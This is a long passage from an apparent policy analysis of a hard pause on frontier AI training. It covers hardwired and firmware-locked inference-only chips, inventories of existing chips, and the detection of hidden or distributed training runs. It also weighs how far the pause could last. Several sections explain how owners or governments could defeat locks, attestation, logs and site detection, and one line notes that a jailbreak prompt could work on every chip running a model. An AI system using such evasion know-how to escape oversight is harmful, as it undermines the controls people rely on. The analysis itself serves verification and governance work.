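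Specialized chips also leave part of inference to general-purpose ones. *Nvidia and Cerebras Team Up to Split AI Inference in Two* (Faisal, 2026) describes a deal, announced on 1 December, under which Nvidia's chips will process the prompt and Cerebras' wafers will generate the answer. As with Huawei's prefill chips, a chip that processes prompts fast also suits the arithmetic of training. Under a hard pause, new systems of this kind would therefore need a different prompt-processing chip that was just as fast but could not train models. Huxiu puts Nvidia's share of the inference chip market at 74 percent, so most of the hardware that now runs models would need a replacement that the industry does not yet make in volume.

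### Building the weights into the chip

The chip company Taalas has built a processor, the HC1, that can run only one model, because the eight billion weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B are built into its silicon. According to Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026), the HC1 draws about 200 watts and produces 16,960 tokens a second, about 48 times as many as Nvidia's processors and 8.5 times as many as Cerebras' wafers on the same model. The comparison implies about 350 tokens a second for Nvidia, which is probably the speed for a single user. Nvidia's chips serve many users at once, so their total output would be much closer to the HC1's.

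The HC1 is fast because it never has to fetch the weights. An ordinary multiplier takes an input and a weight, both of which can change. If the weight is always 3, the circuit can be much smaller, because it only has to triple the input. A hardwired chip contains billions of these fixed connections. Software can't change the 3 to a 4, so for most of the chip's arithmetic, the barrier to training a different model is physical.

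The barrier is incomplete because a hardwired chip still needs some ordinary multipliers and some rewritable memory. It needs them to compare each new token with the earlier ones, a step that multiplies two numbers that both depend on the conversation. An attacker might try to train a model on these parts alone, but they are a small portion of the chip, and the designer can wire them to perform only the steps the approved model needs.

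Hardwiring a frontier model would be a much larger job than hardwiring Llama 3.1 8B. At eight billion weights per chip, a trillion-weight model would need 125 chips, each with a different pattern because it holds different weights. A full set of masks for an advanced chip can cost more than $10 million, so 125 sets would cost over $1.25 billion. Designers could cut this sharply by keeping most mask layers identical across the chips and putting the weights in just a few. Denser circuits would also reduce the number of chips. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) proposes hardwired processors to reduce the energy language models use. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese chip company Cambricon contributed to the paper, so both Chinese and Western engineers have worked on the idea.

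AMD announced in August that it would buy Taalas. Nexithon Technologies sees a commercial risk in the purchase, because leading models change every few months and a hardwired chip starts to go out of date as soon as it works. A pause would remove much of this risk. If nobody could train a better frontier model for ten years, a chip that ran today's best one would stay useful until it wore out. The hard pause would create a market for the chips it depends on, but manufacturers have little reason to develop them at frontier scale before governments commit to one.

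### Limiting memory or links

Designers could instead leave the weights changeable and restrict other parts of the chip. They could give it little memory, slow links, or memory that wears out with rewriting, such as the flash that phones use for storage. *HyPAIC* (2026) proposes a personal computer that would run trillion-weight models from high-bandwidth flash. Ordinary flash cells survive some thousands of rewrites, and the most durable survive about a hundred thousand. A training program that wrote its weights to flash at every step would wear out the memory long before the millionth step, but loading a new approved model rewrites each cell only once.

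This limit is physical, but an owner could avoid it by keeping the weights in another kind of memory during training. A flash-based chip would therefore also need limits on its ordinary memory and its connections to external memory.

The United States has tried limiting the links between chips. Its October 2022 export rules restricted chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links. Nvidia responded with the H800 for Chinese customers, which had less than half the link speed of the H100 but did AI arithmetic just as fast. The United States dropped link speed as a criterion in October 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, writing software to make better use of the slow links. Halving the link speed was therefore not enough to prevent training, and an effective limit would have to be many times stricter.

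A strict limit could still fail if training methods improved. In the 1-gigabit example, the 50 groups exchange gradients at every step. Researchers have developed methods that let each group train alone for a hundred steps or more before sharing results with the others. If the groups exchanged the same amount of data once every hundred steps, the average delay would fall from 32 seconds per step to about a third of a second, and the links would barely slow training. Barnett lists this kind of distributed training among the developments that could cause governments to lose their ability to restrain AI.

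Limits on memory and links are much stronger together than separately. If each chip has little memory, a copy of the model has to be spread over hundreds or thousands of chips, which have to exchange intermediate results for every word. Comparing the copies less often doesn't reduce this traffic. In the example, each group of chips would process about 170,000 words a second, once forward and once backward. A cap on links could make that impossible while still allowing a few thousand words a second for inference. But an inference company spreads the cost of its chips by answering many users at once. The cap would limit that too, so tightening it to restrict training further would make each answer more expensive.

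### Locking the chip with firmware

A cheaper approach would be to keep making general-purpose chips and restrict them with firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip. The manufacturer would store a public cryptographic key in each chip. An authority would examine a model and the program that runs it, then sign both with the matching private key, but it would never sign a training program. The chip would check signatures and load only weights and programs with valid ones.

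Such a lock is flexible, because the authority could approve a new model without anyone having to make new chips. But an owner with time and a laboratory could look for a flaw in the firmware, or disturb the voltage during the check so that the chip skips a step. Someone could also steal the private key. Any of these could unlock every chip of the same design, and the unlocked chips would be fully capable of training models.

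Nvidia's attempt to keep its graphics cards away from cryptocurrency miners shows how such a lock can fail. In February 2021 the company began selling the RTX 3060, a card with a limiter that roughly halved its speed at mining Ethereum. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limit, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash published software that restored full mining speed on most cards with the limiter. Designers could protect AI chips much better than a consumer graphics card, but the chips would have to withstand governments, which have far more resources than miners. A government that left the pause could also order its own companies to help unlock the chips.

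| Design | What obstructs training | Can an owner undo it? | Can the chip switch to another approved model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the circuits | Most multipliers work with one fixed set of numbers | Hardly, since changing the weights takes a new chip | No |
| Weights in flash | The memory wears out | Partly, with other memory | Yes |
| Little memory and slow links | Training takes too long | Partly, with more chips and better methods | Yes |
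| Firmware lock | The chip rejects unsigned programs | Yes, with a stolen key or a flaw | Yes |

Hardwiring offers by far the strongest protection but the least flexibility. If permitted chips had only a firmware lock, manufacturers would build millions of potential training chips over a ten-year pause, and all the locks would depend on the same few keys.

### How many weak chips equal a strong one?

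Limits on memory and links make a chip slower at training without making training impossible, so an owner could try to compensate with numbers. In the earlier example, 50,000 training chips took 28 days. If permitted chips were slower at training by some factor, the penalty, a run would take:

days = 28 × 50,000 × penalty ÷ number of chips

Half a million chips is about 8 percent of Nvidia's expected shipments for 2026. With a penalty of 10, that many permitted chips could finish the run in the same 28 days. With a penalty of 100 they would need 280 days, and with a penalty of 1,000 almost eight years. Five million chips would cut those eight years to 280 days. The penalty would have to cover the whole system, including the time chips spend waiting for one another.

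The op-ed's condition that the chips be unusable in practice for training therefore has to specify a minimum slowdown, which depends on how many permitted chips the world makes. A design that was safe when factories had made 100,000 chips could be unsafe at ten million. Better training methods would also shorten training, so a slowdown that was just sufficient at the start of a pause would be too small a few years later.

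Before approving a design, an authority could measure the penalty by giving engineers a few thousand sample chips, all the documentation and permission to change the software, and having them train a small model as fast as they could. This would be more reliable than the manufacturer's specifications, though it would miss methods nobody had thought of yet. Errors in the test would matter least for a hardwired chip, because most of its circuits would be useless for a new model even if training methods improved greatly.

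### Reinforcement learning and generated data

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, which is inference, and learns from its attempts, which is training. By the earlier rule of thumb, each token takes about two operations per weight to generate and six to learn from. But the model generates tokens one at a time, which keeps the chip waiting for data from memory, so generation can take longer than you would expect from the number of operations.

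Suppose that generation uses 5 percent of a chip's arithmetic speed and learning uses 40 percent. Each word then takes 40 units of time to generate (2 ÷ 0.05) and 15 to learn from (6 ÷ 0.4), so generation takes up 73 percent of the total time. If inference-only chips took over the generation, a laboratory with a fixed stock of training chips could do almost four times as much reinforcement learning. A country with a hidden training cluster could therefore use legal inference-only chips to do much more reinforcement learning.

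Hardwired chips would be less useful for reinforcement learning than other designs, because it works best when the attempts come from the latest version of the model, and a hardwired chip's weights never change. Attempts from the original version would still help at first, but less and less as the new model became more different from it.

Permitted chips could also generate training text. At the HC1's speed, 1,000 chips could produce 20 trillion tokens, the amount used in the earlier training example, in about two weeks. Text from a model with eight billion weights would do little to improve a frontier model, but text from an approved frontier model could be more valuable, especially in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and keep only the correct ones. Generating the text does not break the chip rule, because somebody still has to train the new model on other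 hardware, but it makes that hardware more productive.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider the diversion of new chips solved only when every chip that could contribute to a violation is under control. By that standard, governments would need to track inference-only chips too. Tracking them would matter less than tracking training chips, since they could only assist a secret program that already had training chips.

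### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, for instance on medical records or a company's code. It takes much less computing than training a model from the beginning. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, also greatly reduces the memory needed. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter, whose output is added to theirs. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights. A typical adapter reduces the 4,096 inputs to 16 numbers, then expands these to 4,096 outputs, which takes 131,072 weights, or 0.8 percent as many.

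If an adapter for the trillion-weight model had 10 billion weights, training it at 16 bytes per weight would require 0.16 terabytes of memory, plus 0.5 terabytes for the original weights at 4 bits each. Three TPU 8i chips could hold this, not counting intermediate results. A memory limit that prevented people from training a frontier model could therefore still allow them to fine-tune one.

Even the HC1 accepts LoRA adapters, and Nexithon Technologies reports that only larger changes require a new chip. A circuit that runs only forward cannot compute gradients in the normal way, but its owner could train the adapter on a few older chips and then load it. An owner without older chips could change the adapter at random and keep the changes that improved the model's score. This is slow but requires only inference.

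Adapters also weaken the advantage of hardwired chips in reinforcement learning. The trainer could update only the adapter and load each new version onto the chips, which would then generate attempts from the latest model. An attempt graded pass or fail provides only about one bit of information, so a small adapter may be able to store much of what the model learns. This could be a serious gap, because reinforcement learning has accounted for much of AI's recent progress.

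Governments could ban adapters, but then hospitals and companies could not adapt a model to their own work. They could instead require a signature for each adapter, which would bring back the firmware lock and its weaknesses. A broken lock would be less serious on a hardwired chip, though, because the owner could only modify an approved model within limits, whereas an unlocked general-purpose chip could be used to train a new one.

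### Who would approve the models?

"Approved" implies that some authority decides which models the new chips may run. Each government could approve its own models, but a government that had trained a model in secret could then approve it and have legal factories make chips for it. A joint body that needed both the United States and China to agree would close this loophole, but it could deadlock.

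A fixed list of approved models would give the authority less discretion. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous advances in AI while preserving access to current, safe applications. In a hard pause, the list would similarly be limited to models that existed on an agreed date. There would be no new frontier models to judge, but the parties would still have to decide which existing models were safe enough and whether laboratories could add models they had finished but not released.

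With hardwired chips, model approval would be part of factory inspections. The laboratory would submit its final weights, and the authority would record a digital fingerprint of the file. Software would convert the weights into a wiring pattern. Inspectors would repeat this conversion from the approved file and compare the result with the factory's masks, which they would already be checking.

Inspectors would need access to the weights for this, and American and Chinese laboratories would not want to reveal such valuable secrets to each other's inspectors. The comparison could take place on computers in a sealed room, with inspectors allowed to take out only the result. Alternatively, governments could approve only open-weight models, which anyone can already download. A well-equipped laboratory that stole a chip could also recover the weights by stripping the chip layer by layer and photographing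 the wiring. It could not train a new model on that chip, but it could fine-tune its copy of the approved model on other hardware.

### When an approved model becomes dangerous or outdated

An approved model can turn out to be more dangerous than its examiners thought. Users might find a way to make it help with a biological weapon, or connect many copies into a system that can do far more than one copy. Barnett lists inference scaling, which means using more computing on each task to get better results, as one of the developments that could defeat government restraint. A hard pause would allow this, since factories would continue to add inference chips. AI systems could therefore keep getting more capable even if no one trained a new model.

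*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists restricting training and restricting inference as separate capacities that authorities may need. Its reasons for restricting inference include misuse and uncontrolled AI research by AI systems. The second is especially relevant to a pause. The ban on making training chips does not stop researchers from using approved models to find more efficient training methods, which would make any hidden training chips more useful.

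How a government could withdraw a model depends on the chip. With a firmware lock, the government could cancel the model's signature, and chips that received the update would stop running it. Owners could avoid the update by keeping a chip offline, unless the manufacturer made the chip stop working without a new license every month. On a hardwired chip, the government could correct small faults with an adapter, but it would have to recall or disconnect the chip if the model itself was the problem.

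Hardwiring the weights and adding a license that expires would provide a better defense than either method alone. If someone broke the license lock, the chip's owner could keep running a model that the authority had withdrawn, which could be serious, but still couldn't use the chip for training. The combination would also let whoever issued the licenses switch off another country's AI, so each government would probably insist on controlling its own licenses.

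Models would also become outdated. A model trained in 2026 would have no information about a law passed in 2030, although users could put the law's text in the prompt or let the model search for it. Security would be harder to maintain because attackers would have ten years to study the same few models, and a prompt that got around a model's safeguards might work on every chip running that model. Operators could respond with filters outside the model or with signed adapters.

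An authority might want to replace a model with a safer or more current version at the same level of capability. Training the trillion-weight model further on a trillion words of recent text would take 6 × 10²⁴ operations, a twentieth of the number used in its original training. Inference-only chips could not do this, so governments would have to keep some of the existing training chips in service under supervision. They would also need a way to check that an update did not make the model more capable, since the same chips could be used for that. For hardwired chips, each update would also require new masks and about three months in the factory.

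## What would happen to the training chips that already exist?

A ban on production affects only future chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate from Epoch AI's data that 20.2 million frontier AI chips already exist. The trillion-weight training run in the earlier examples used 50,000 chips, so the existing stock could supply about 400 such runs at once. The stock is also growing fast, as Nvidia's expected shipments for 2026 alone equal more than a quarter of it.

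Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, mostly large American technology firms. It attributed another 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of these, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

It is easier to find out who owns a chip than where it is. Epoch AI has identified the data centers that house about 15 percent of the stock, or three million chips. It looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so a government with access to company records and electricity bills would find many more.

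The hard pause that Eichengreen and colleagues describe would restrict what factories may make. Krueger also wants to replace existing chips with inference-only ones. The estimate is that governments could locate and govern more than 99.9 percent of existing chips, but "govern" could mean anything from registering a chip to destroying it. The remaining 0.1 percent would be about 20,000 chips. About a million may be missing from public records, so governments would have to find about 98 percent of those. This is plausible if the owners are law-abiding companies, but much less so if a government is hiding the chips.

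### Registering the chips

Governments would probably start with a register in which each owner reported the serial number and address of every chip. Officials would compare these reports with the sales records of chip designers, server makers and dealers. The number of chips declared or scrapped should equal the number that factories had made. If a company had bought 8,000 chips and declared 7,000, inspectors could ask it to account for the other 1,000.

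Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a register of chip locations. A register is cheap, and owners could start listing their chips before governments had agreed on anything else. It would be least reliable for chips that changed hands several times before it existed, and for countries that stay out of the agreement. It also shows only where a chip is, so inspectors would need other methods to find out what the chip is running.

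### Gathering them in declared data centers

Inspectors can't watch millions of chips in thousands of buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore propose moving every chip covered by an agreement into a monitored facility, where an operator could cut power to all of them from a single point. Only one of the eight proposals includes this step.

At 100,000 chips per site, the existing chips would fill about 200 sites. They would draw about 20 gigawatts, assuming roughly a kilowatt per chip, including cooling. Keeping 20 inspectors permanently at each site would take 4,000 people. That is far more than the few hundred inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world, but it is a small number for an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Hospitals and universities that gave up their chips could still use them over the internet,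 as most AI users already do.

Gathering chips into large clusters makes it harder to cheat secretly but could make it easier to withdraw openly. A government that expelled the inspectors would already have its country's chips installed with power and cooling. Using smaller sites with slow connections between them would delay such a government but would require more inspectors.

### Restricting them to inference

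Owners can change how existing chips connect to each other, though they can't rebuild the chips themselves. A common server holds eight H100s with 640 gigabytes of memory in total. The trillion-weight model from the earlier examples takes up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, so one server can run it. Training the same model takes at least 16 terabytes of memory, which requires at least 25 servers exchanging data constantly. If technicians removed the fast network between servers and left each with an ordinary internet connection, the servers could still run models for users, though less efficiently, but they would be poor at training.

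Inspectors can check this by looking at the cables. But technicians could put the cables back within weeks, so inspectors would have to keep visiting.

The method also works less well on newer hardware. Nvidia's GB300 system connects 72 chips in a single rack, with about 20 terabytes of fast memory. One rack can hold everything needed to train the trillion-weight model, so cutting its connections to other racks no longer splits up the model. A rack working alone would still need more than ten years for the run in the example, but there is a risk that many racks could each train a copy and combine the results from time to time.

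Governments could instead order owners to install firmware that runs only signed programs. This would preserve more of the chips' speed for inference, but it would have the weaknesses of any firmware lock, and the chips' designers did not build them to withstand tampering by their owners.

### Switching them off, or buying and destroying them

Barnett writes that if governments did not trust the monitoring, they could power off or disconnect their chips as a last resort and let inspectors from rival states confirm that they had done so. They would then lose the income and services that inference provides, which would make restraint much more expensive.

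Destruction is harder to reverse. A government would buy the chips, and inspectors would check their serial numbers against the register and watch a machine shred the chips. At a hypothetical $25,000 per chip, buying all 20.2 million would cost about $500 billion. Destruction would also remove the danger that a government could leave the pause with a working stock of training chips on its territory, which no other option does as completely.

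Krueger's plan to replace the chips would avoid a long interruption in AI services if the new chips arrived before the old ones were taken out of service. Replacing 20.2 million chips one for one would take almost three and a half years at 5.9 million a year, the number that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026. Faster inference-only chips would shorten this, because fewer could do the same work. Until then the old chips would have to keep running under inspection, so even a plan that ended in their destruction would need several years of monitoring.

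### Letting them wear out

Governments could also do nothing and wait. AI chips run hot, and they do fail. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the run about 200 times in 54 days. If each fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 8 percent of its chips a year:

200 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 0.08

The true rate of permanent loss was probably lower, since technicians can fix many faults by restarting a server or replacing a part. Even at 8 percent a year, 43 percent of the 20.2 million chips, or almost nine million, would still work after ten years. The stock would take about 70 years to fall to the 50,000 chips in the earlier example. Failures may become more frequent as chips age, but they would have to become many times more frequent to matter within a ten-year pause.

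Technology companies usually spread the cost of their servers over five or six years in their accounts. That period reflects when newer chips make old ones uneconomical more than when the old ones break. In 2025 Google said that its seven- and eight-year-old AI chips were still fully in use. A hard pause would give owners more reason to keep training chips, because no better ones would be coming. Owners who used theirs only for inference might scrap them once efficient inference-only chips were available, and inspectors would then have to track the scrapped chips. Chips hidden for later use would hardly wear until they were switched on.

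Wear would therefore do little to end the existing chips' capacity for training, though it would slowly weaken a cluster in constant use, particularly if its owner couldn't get spare parts.

### Checking that a declared chip is not training

Any plan that keeps the existing chips running depends on whether inspectors can tell what the chips are computing. Barnett adds that some training should remain legal, such as small runs and runs for narrow, safe purposes. Inspectors would then have to tell approved training from unapproved, which is harder than telling training from inference.

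They could begin with power and network traffic. Chips in a large training run alternate between computing and exchanging gradients, so the site's power use and network traffic can rise and fall in a regular rhythm, every few seconds in the 50,000-chip example. During inference, they vary with user demand from hour to hour. Traffic between groups of chips is especially informative, because groups that train together exchange gradients at every step, while groups running separate copies of a model for different users exchange almost no data. A meter on the cables between groups would show the difference without revealing what users had typed.

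Meters and network taps already exist, but researchers still have to establish how well the patterns identify training when the operator is trying to deceive inspectors. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), which is part of this research, cites measurements of the power that eight-chip servers use during training. It also cites work on recognizing training from timing and memory use when inspectors can trust neither the chip nor its host computer. Reinforcement learning is likely to be the hardest kind of training to detect, because the model spends much of the time generating answers, as it does for users.

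Re-running sampled work would give inspectors more direct evidence. The operator would keep a log of everything the chips had done: which model ran, what went in and what came out. Inspectors would pick entries at random, repeat the computation on a machine they trusted and compare the results. If 1 percent of the entries were false, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them with a probability of:

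1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent

The sample can be this small no matter how long the log is. But a correct log proves only that the chips did the work listed in it, so the entries also have to account for all of the chips' time. Otherwise an operator could train a model in the gaps. Inspectors would compare the log with the power meter, since a chip that was supposedly idle should use little power. The same computation can also give slightly different results on different hardware, because the order of additions affects the rounding, so inspectors have to accept small differences without letting fraud through. The logs also contain private conversations, which raises a legal difficulty, and the trusted machine would have to check them without showing them to anyone.

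On-chip attestation would let inspectors check what software a chip has loaded. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip. When a program loads, the chip computes a short fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with the key, and an inspector anywhere can check the signature. Nvidia's chips have had a form of this since the H100, but older chips lack it. It can confirm that a chip is genuine and runs the expected firmware, but this is far from proof that the chip has never trained a model.

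Attestation also works only if the owner cannot extract the key or tamper with the machine around it. In October 2025 academic researchers showed that equipment costing less than $1,000 could extract such keys from Intel and AMD server processors, and that this undermined Nvidia's attestation too. A government would have far better equipment, so inspectors could not rely on attestation in a building they never entered.

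Controls that stop a chip from running forbidden work are less developed than those that only report. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) notes that they are still largely policy proposals, without designs that engineers could build. It also criticizes the simplest version, a switch that turns off the whole chip, because this would interrupt all legitimate work on the same system.

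Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about the system as a whole. They expect that tamper-proof cameras, power and network measurements, on-chip mechanisms, re-running, and inspectors with constant access to the chips would together be enough to prevent violations. They are confident because, where these methods leave doubt, inspectors can have the hardware switched off, and if necessary the whole site. Inspectors, cameras and power switches work today. The methods that would let chips continue useful work with little intrusion are unfinished, and it is not yet known whether outside measurements can make up for the missing security of older chips.

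A government could therefore stop declared chips from training now, if it accepted frequent shutdowns and foreign inspectors in its data centers. Better monitoring would mostly make enforcement cheaper and less intrusive, but that could decide whether a pause happens, since governments are more likely to agree to one that leaves their AI services running.

### Chips that nobody declares

Smugglers can move large numbers of chips out of official view. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That is seven times the 20,000 chips that could escape worldwide under Krueger's figure. The comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because chips hidden from American customs officers are not necessarily hidden from the Chinese government.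 Many of them run in commercial data centers, and China could require the owners to declare them. Without China's help, other countries would struggle to find them.

Inspectors looking for undeclared chips can use sales documents, building permits, employees and informants to find a site. Satellite images can show its cooling equipment, and electricity companies can see a large load that barely changes between day and night. Each of these signs is less distinctive at smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program searching satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four below that size. This is a single test with few small sites, and intelligence agencies may do better.

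Inspectors can use electricity records to list places to visit. Koopmanschap and Barten use an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably too low. Smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines can have similar loads. With the local government's help, inspectors could visit all of these sites. But there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use as much power.

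How much a hidden site matters depends on how fast it can train. The earlier run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations takes about 4.2 million chip-days on H100-class chips working at a third of full speed. The table sets the resulting times beside Koopmanschap and Barten's assessment of detection:

| Hidden cluster, in H100-equivalents | Power | Time for the earlier run | Time for a run ten times larger | Could inspectors find it? |
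|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 6 weeks | 14 months | Probably, even if someone tried to hide it |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 14 months | 11 years | Mostly, unless someone tried to hide it |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 11 years | Over 100 years | Much less likely |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years | Hardly, from physical signs alone |

Clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips are worrying because they could train a serious model during a ten-year pause, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a determined government could hide one. They think this would be difficult at the upper end of the range. Such a site would need a supply of chips, a large power connection and staff who all kept quiet for years, which is why five of the eight proposals they compared include protection for whistleblowers.

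The 20,000 chips left over from Krueger's 99.9 percent fall inside this range. If one government held them all in one place and each were as fast as an H100, they could complete the earlier run in about seven months. A run ten times larger would take more than five and a half years. The missing chips would probably belong to many owners in many countries, most of whom had lost track of them. Reaching 99.9 percent would be a very good result, but it would not by itself rule out a secret run of the size in the example.

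The table would also look different if the aim were to prevent more than frontier training. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban training runs above limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. In a year, about 95,000 H100s working at a third of full speed would reach the highest limit, and 95 would reach the lowest. One proposal has a separate limit of 10²³ operations for further training of a finished model, which 1,000 such chips would reach in under four days. A hard pause would have a realistic chance of finding the clusters that mattered if it tried only to hold back the frontier, but not if it tried to stop all dangerous fine-tuning. As training methods improved, a given capability would take fewer chips, so holding back the frontier would gradually become more like stopping all dangerous fine-tuning.

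### Training spread over many small sites

A government might try to connect many small sites instead of using one large one. A hundred sites with 1,000 chips each would have as much computing power as a single cluster of 100,000, and satellites and electricity records work poorly for detecting sites of that size.

Such training is possible on a modest scale. In late 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained a model with ten billion weights on a trillion words, using chips on three continents. By the rule of thumb, that took 6 × 10²² operations, 1/2,000 as many as the run in the example. Later runs of this kind have been larger.

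The connections between sites make it hard to go much further. For a trillion-weight model, one full set of updates at 4 bytes per weight is 4 terabytes, which a site with a 10-gigabit connection would need 53 minutes to send. In that time, 100,000 chips at a third of full speed could do almost 900 training steps. If sites exchange updates so rarely, their copies of the model drift apart and the combined model performs worse. Researchers can compress the updates a great deal, so this limit depends on the state of research and could weaken considerably over a decade.

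Spreading the chips also gives inspectors more chances. Suppose that each small site has a 98 percent chance of staying hidden for a year, independently of the others. The chance that all hundred stay hidden is:

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13 percent

The chances would not be fully independent, since the same people would supply and run the sites. That also means inspectors who found one site could follow its suppliers, staff and network connections to others. Some researchers are already working on how to recognize a training run that a customer has split among several cloud companies, which is a commercial version of the problem. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* also cites this work.

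Gaming cards are another gap, because people own many millions of them and no government could gather them all. Koopmanschap and Barten analyze only specialized AI chips, but they warn that training over slow connections could eventually use gaming cards too. Each card has little memory and is usually in a private home, so a state that wanted to train a frontier model would do much better with stolen or hidden AI chips while it could get them.

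## How long could a pause last?

Eichengreen and colleagues estimate that a well-implemented pause could last ten years or longer, depending partly on how fast training efficiency grows. Training efficiency is the capability a laboratory gets per unit of training compute, and a ban on making training chips does not directly stop researchers from raising it.

A pause could also collapse early for political reasons. If it doesn't, its length depends on how far behind a violator starts and how quickly the violator catches up.

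### How long a lead takes to disappear

Researchers combine hardware and methods in a measure called effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in training efficiency since some reference date. Suppose that a dangerous model needs K times as much effective compute as a violator has when the pause begins. If training efficiency grows g-fold a year and the violator's usable hardware changes h-fold a year, then the violator's effective compute grows by a factor of g × h every year. It reaches the required level after T years, when (gh)ᵀ = K. Taking logarithms gives:

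T = ln K ÷ ln(gh)

This simplified model is not the research team's own, but it shows what anyone who expects a ten-year pause has to assume. Suppose a violator starts with a hundredth of the effective compute needed (K = 100) and its stock of chips stays the same (h = 1). The pause then lasts 4.2 years if efficiency triples every year, or 11.4 years if efficiency grows by 50% every year.

The formula also gives the number of hidden chips that governments could miss and still have the pause last ten years. This calculation assumes that, with the methods known at the start of the pause, a dangerous model would take 1.2 × 10²⁸ operations, a hundred times as many as the trillion-weight run in the earlier examples. It also assumes that the violator trains for a year on H100-class chips at a third of full speed, so each chip contributes about 10²² operations.

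| Yearly growth in efficiency (g) | Duration if K = 100 | K needed for ten years | Hidden chips that would leave this margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 11.4 years | 58 | About 20,000 |
| 2-fold | 6.6 years | 1,024 | About 1,100 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 59,000 | About 19 |

If efficiency grows by about half each year, the slowest rate, governments could miss 20,000 chips, which happens to be the 0.1 percent left over from Krueger's estimate, and still have ten years. If it triples each year, the fastest rate, they could miss only 19 of the world's 20 million AI chips, and no inspectorate could find all the rest. A ten-year pause is therefore plausible at the slowest rate and out of reach at the fastest, unless a dangerous model needs far more computing than this example assumes. Nobody knows how much it would need, but if it needed ten times what the example assumes, governments could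 miss ten times as many chips.

How long a pause could last depends much more on the speed of research than on finding hidden chips. Finding nine-tenths of a violator's chips multiplies K by ten, which adds 2.1 years if efficiency triples annually. Slowing research so that efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year instead of threefold adds more than seven years when K is 100.

The hard pause mainly limits h, the factor by which a violator's hardware grows each year. If factories kept making training chips and enough leaked for a violator to double its hardware every year, the 11.4 years in the table would shrink to 4.2. Ending production keeps h close to 1, and chip failures push it slightly lower. This helps a great deal but addresses only half of the problem.

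T is when a year-long run could first succeed, so the violator would have the finished model about a year later. Starting a longer run sooner would gain little, because the run would begin with older methods. The formula also assumes that efficiency grows steadily, but research sometimes advances suddenly. If efficiency otherwise grew by 50% a year, a new method that cut the compute needed by 90% would shorten the pause by 5.7 years. Barnett considers such new paradigms speculative but thinks they could make limits on training compute obsolete.

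### How fast has training become more efficient?

The compute needed to reach a given capability falls each year by a factor that Barnett puts between 3 and 60. At 60, a hundredfold margin in compute would last a little over a year.

A 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, gives an estimate near the low end. They fitted an equation to over 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023, relating how well a model predicts text to its size, its training data and the year. They found that the compute needed for the same performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold yearly gain in efficiency, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. A hundredfold margin would last 4.4 years at the central rate and less than eight years at the slowest.

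Comparing finished models gives much higher figures. An analyst takes an early model's benchmark score, finds later models that match it, and calculates how much less compute they used. This method includes gains that the older study largely missed, such as better training data and reinforcement learning. It also includes gains from imitation. A small new model can match a large old one partly because its makers trained it on answers from an even better model, whose own training compute the comparison leaves out. These estimates therefore measure how fast others catch up with an existing capability, which may be much faster than anyone can move beyond it.

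A violator trying to build a model better than every approved one would have no better model to imitate. It could still use the approved models to produce training data, but a rate of 60-fold a year looks too fast for this case. That rate is more relevant to a government that wants to keep models below a level some laboratory had reached before the pause.

There is also evidence for slower progress. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace the sources of the efficiency gains made from 2012 to 2023. Ho's rate implies a gain of about 22,000-fold over those years, but using small-scale experiments and a survey of other research, they could account for less than a hundredfold. Most of the rest that they could explain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage grows with the amount of computing. A hundredfold gain in 11 years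 is about 1.5-fold a year, the rate at which a ten-year pause looks realistic.

But a violator with 20,000 chips could run training far larger than those experiments, and would benefit from methods that work best at scale. So the result is more reassuring about someone with a handful of chips than about a state. It also suggests that progress has depended heavily on one or two big discoveries, which makes any forecast for the next ten years less reliable than a smooth curve would imply.

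If efficiency has been tripling every year, a pause that begins with a hundredfold margin lasts ten years only if growth slows to 1.58-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is about two-fifths of the past pace. The ten-year estimate therefore requires either a very large margin or a pause that also slows AI research.

### Would a pause slow research by itself?

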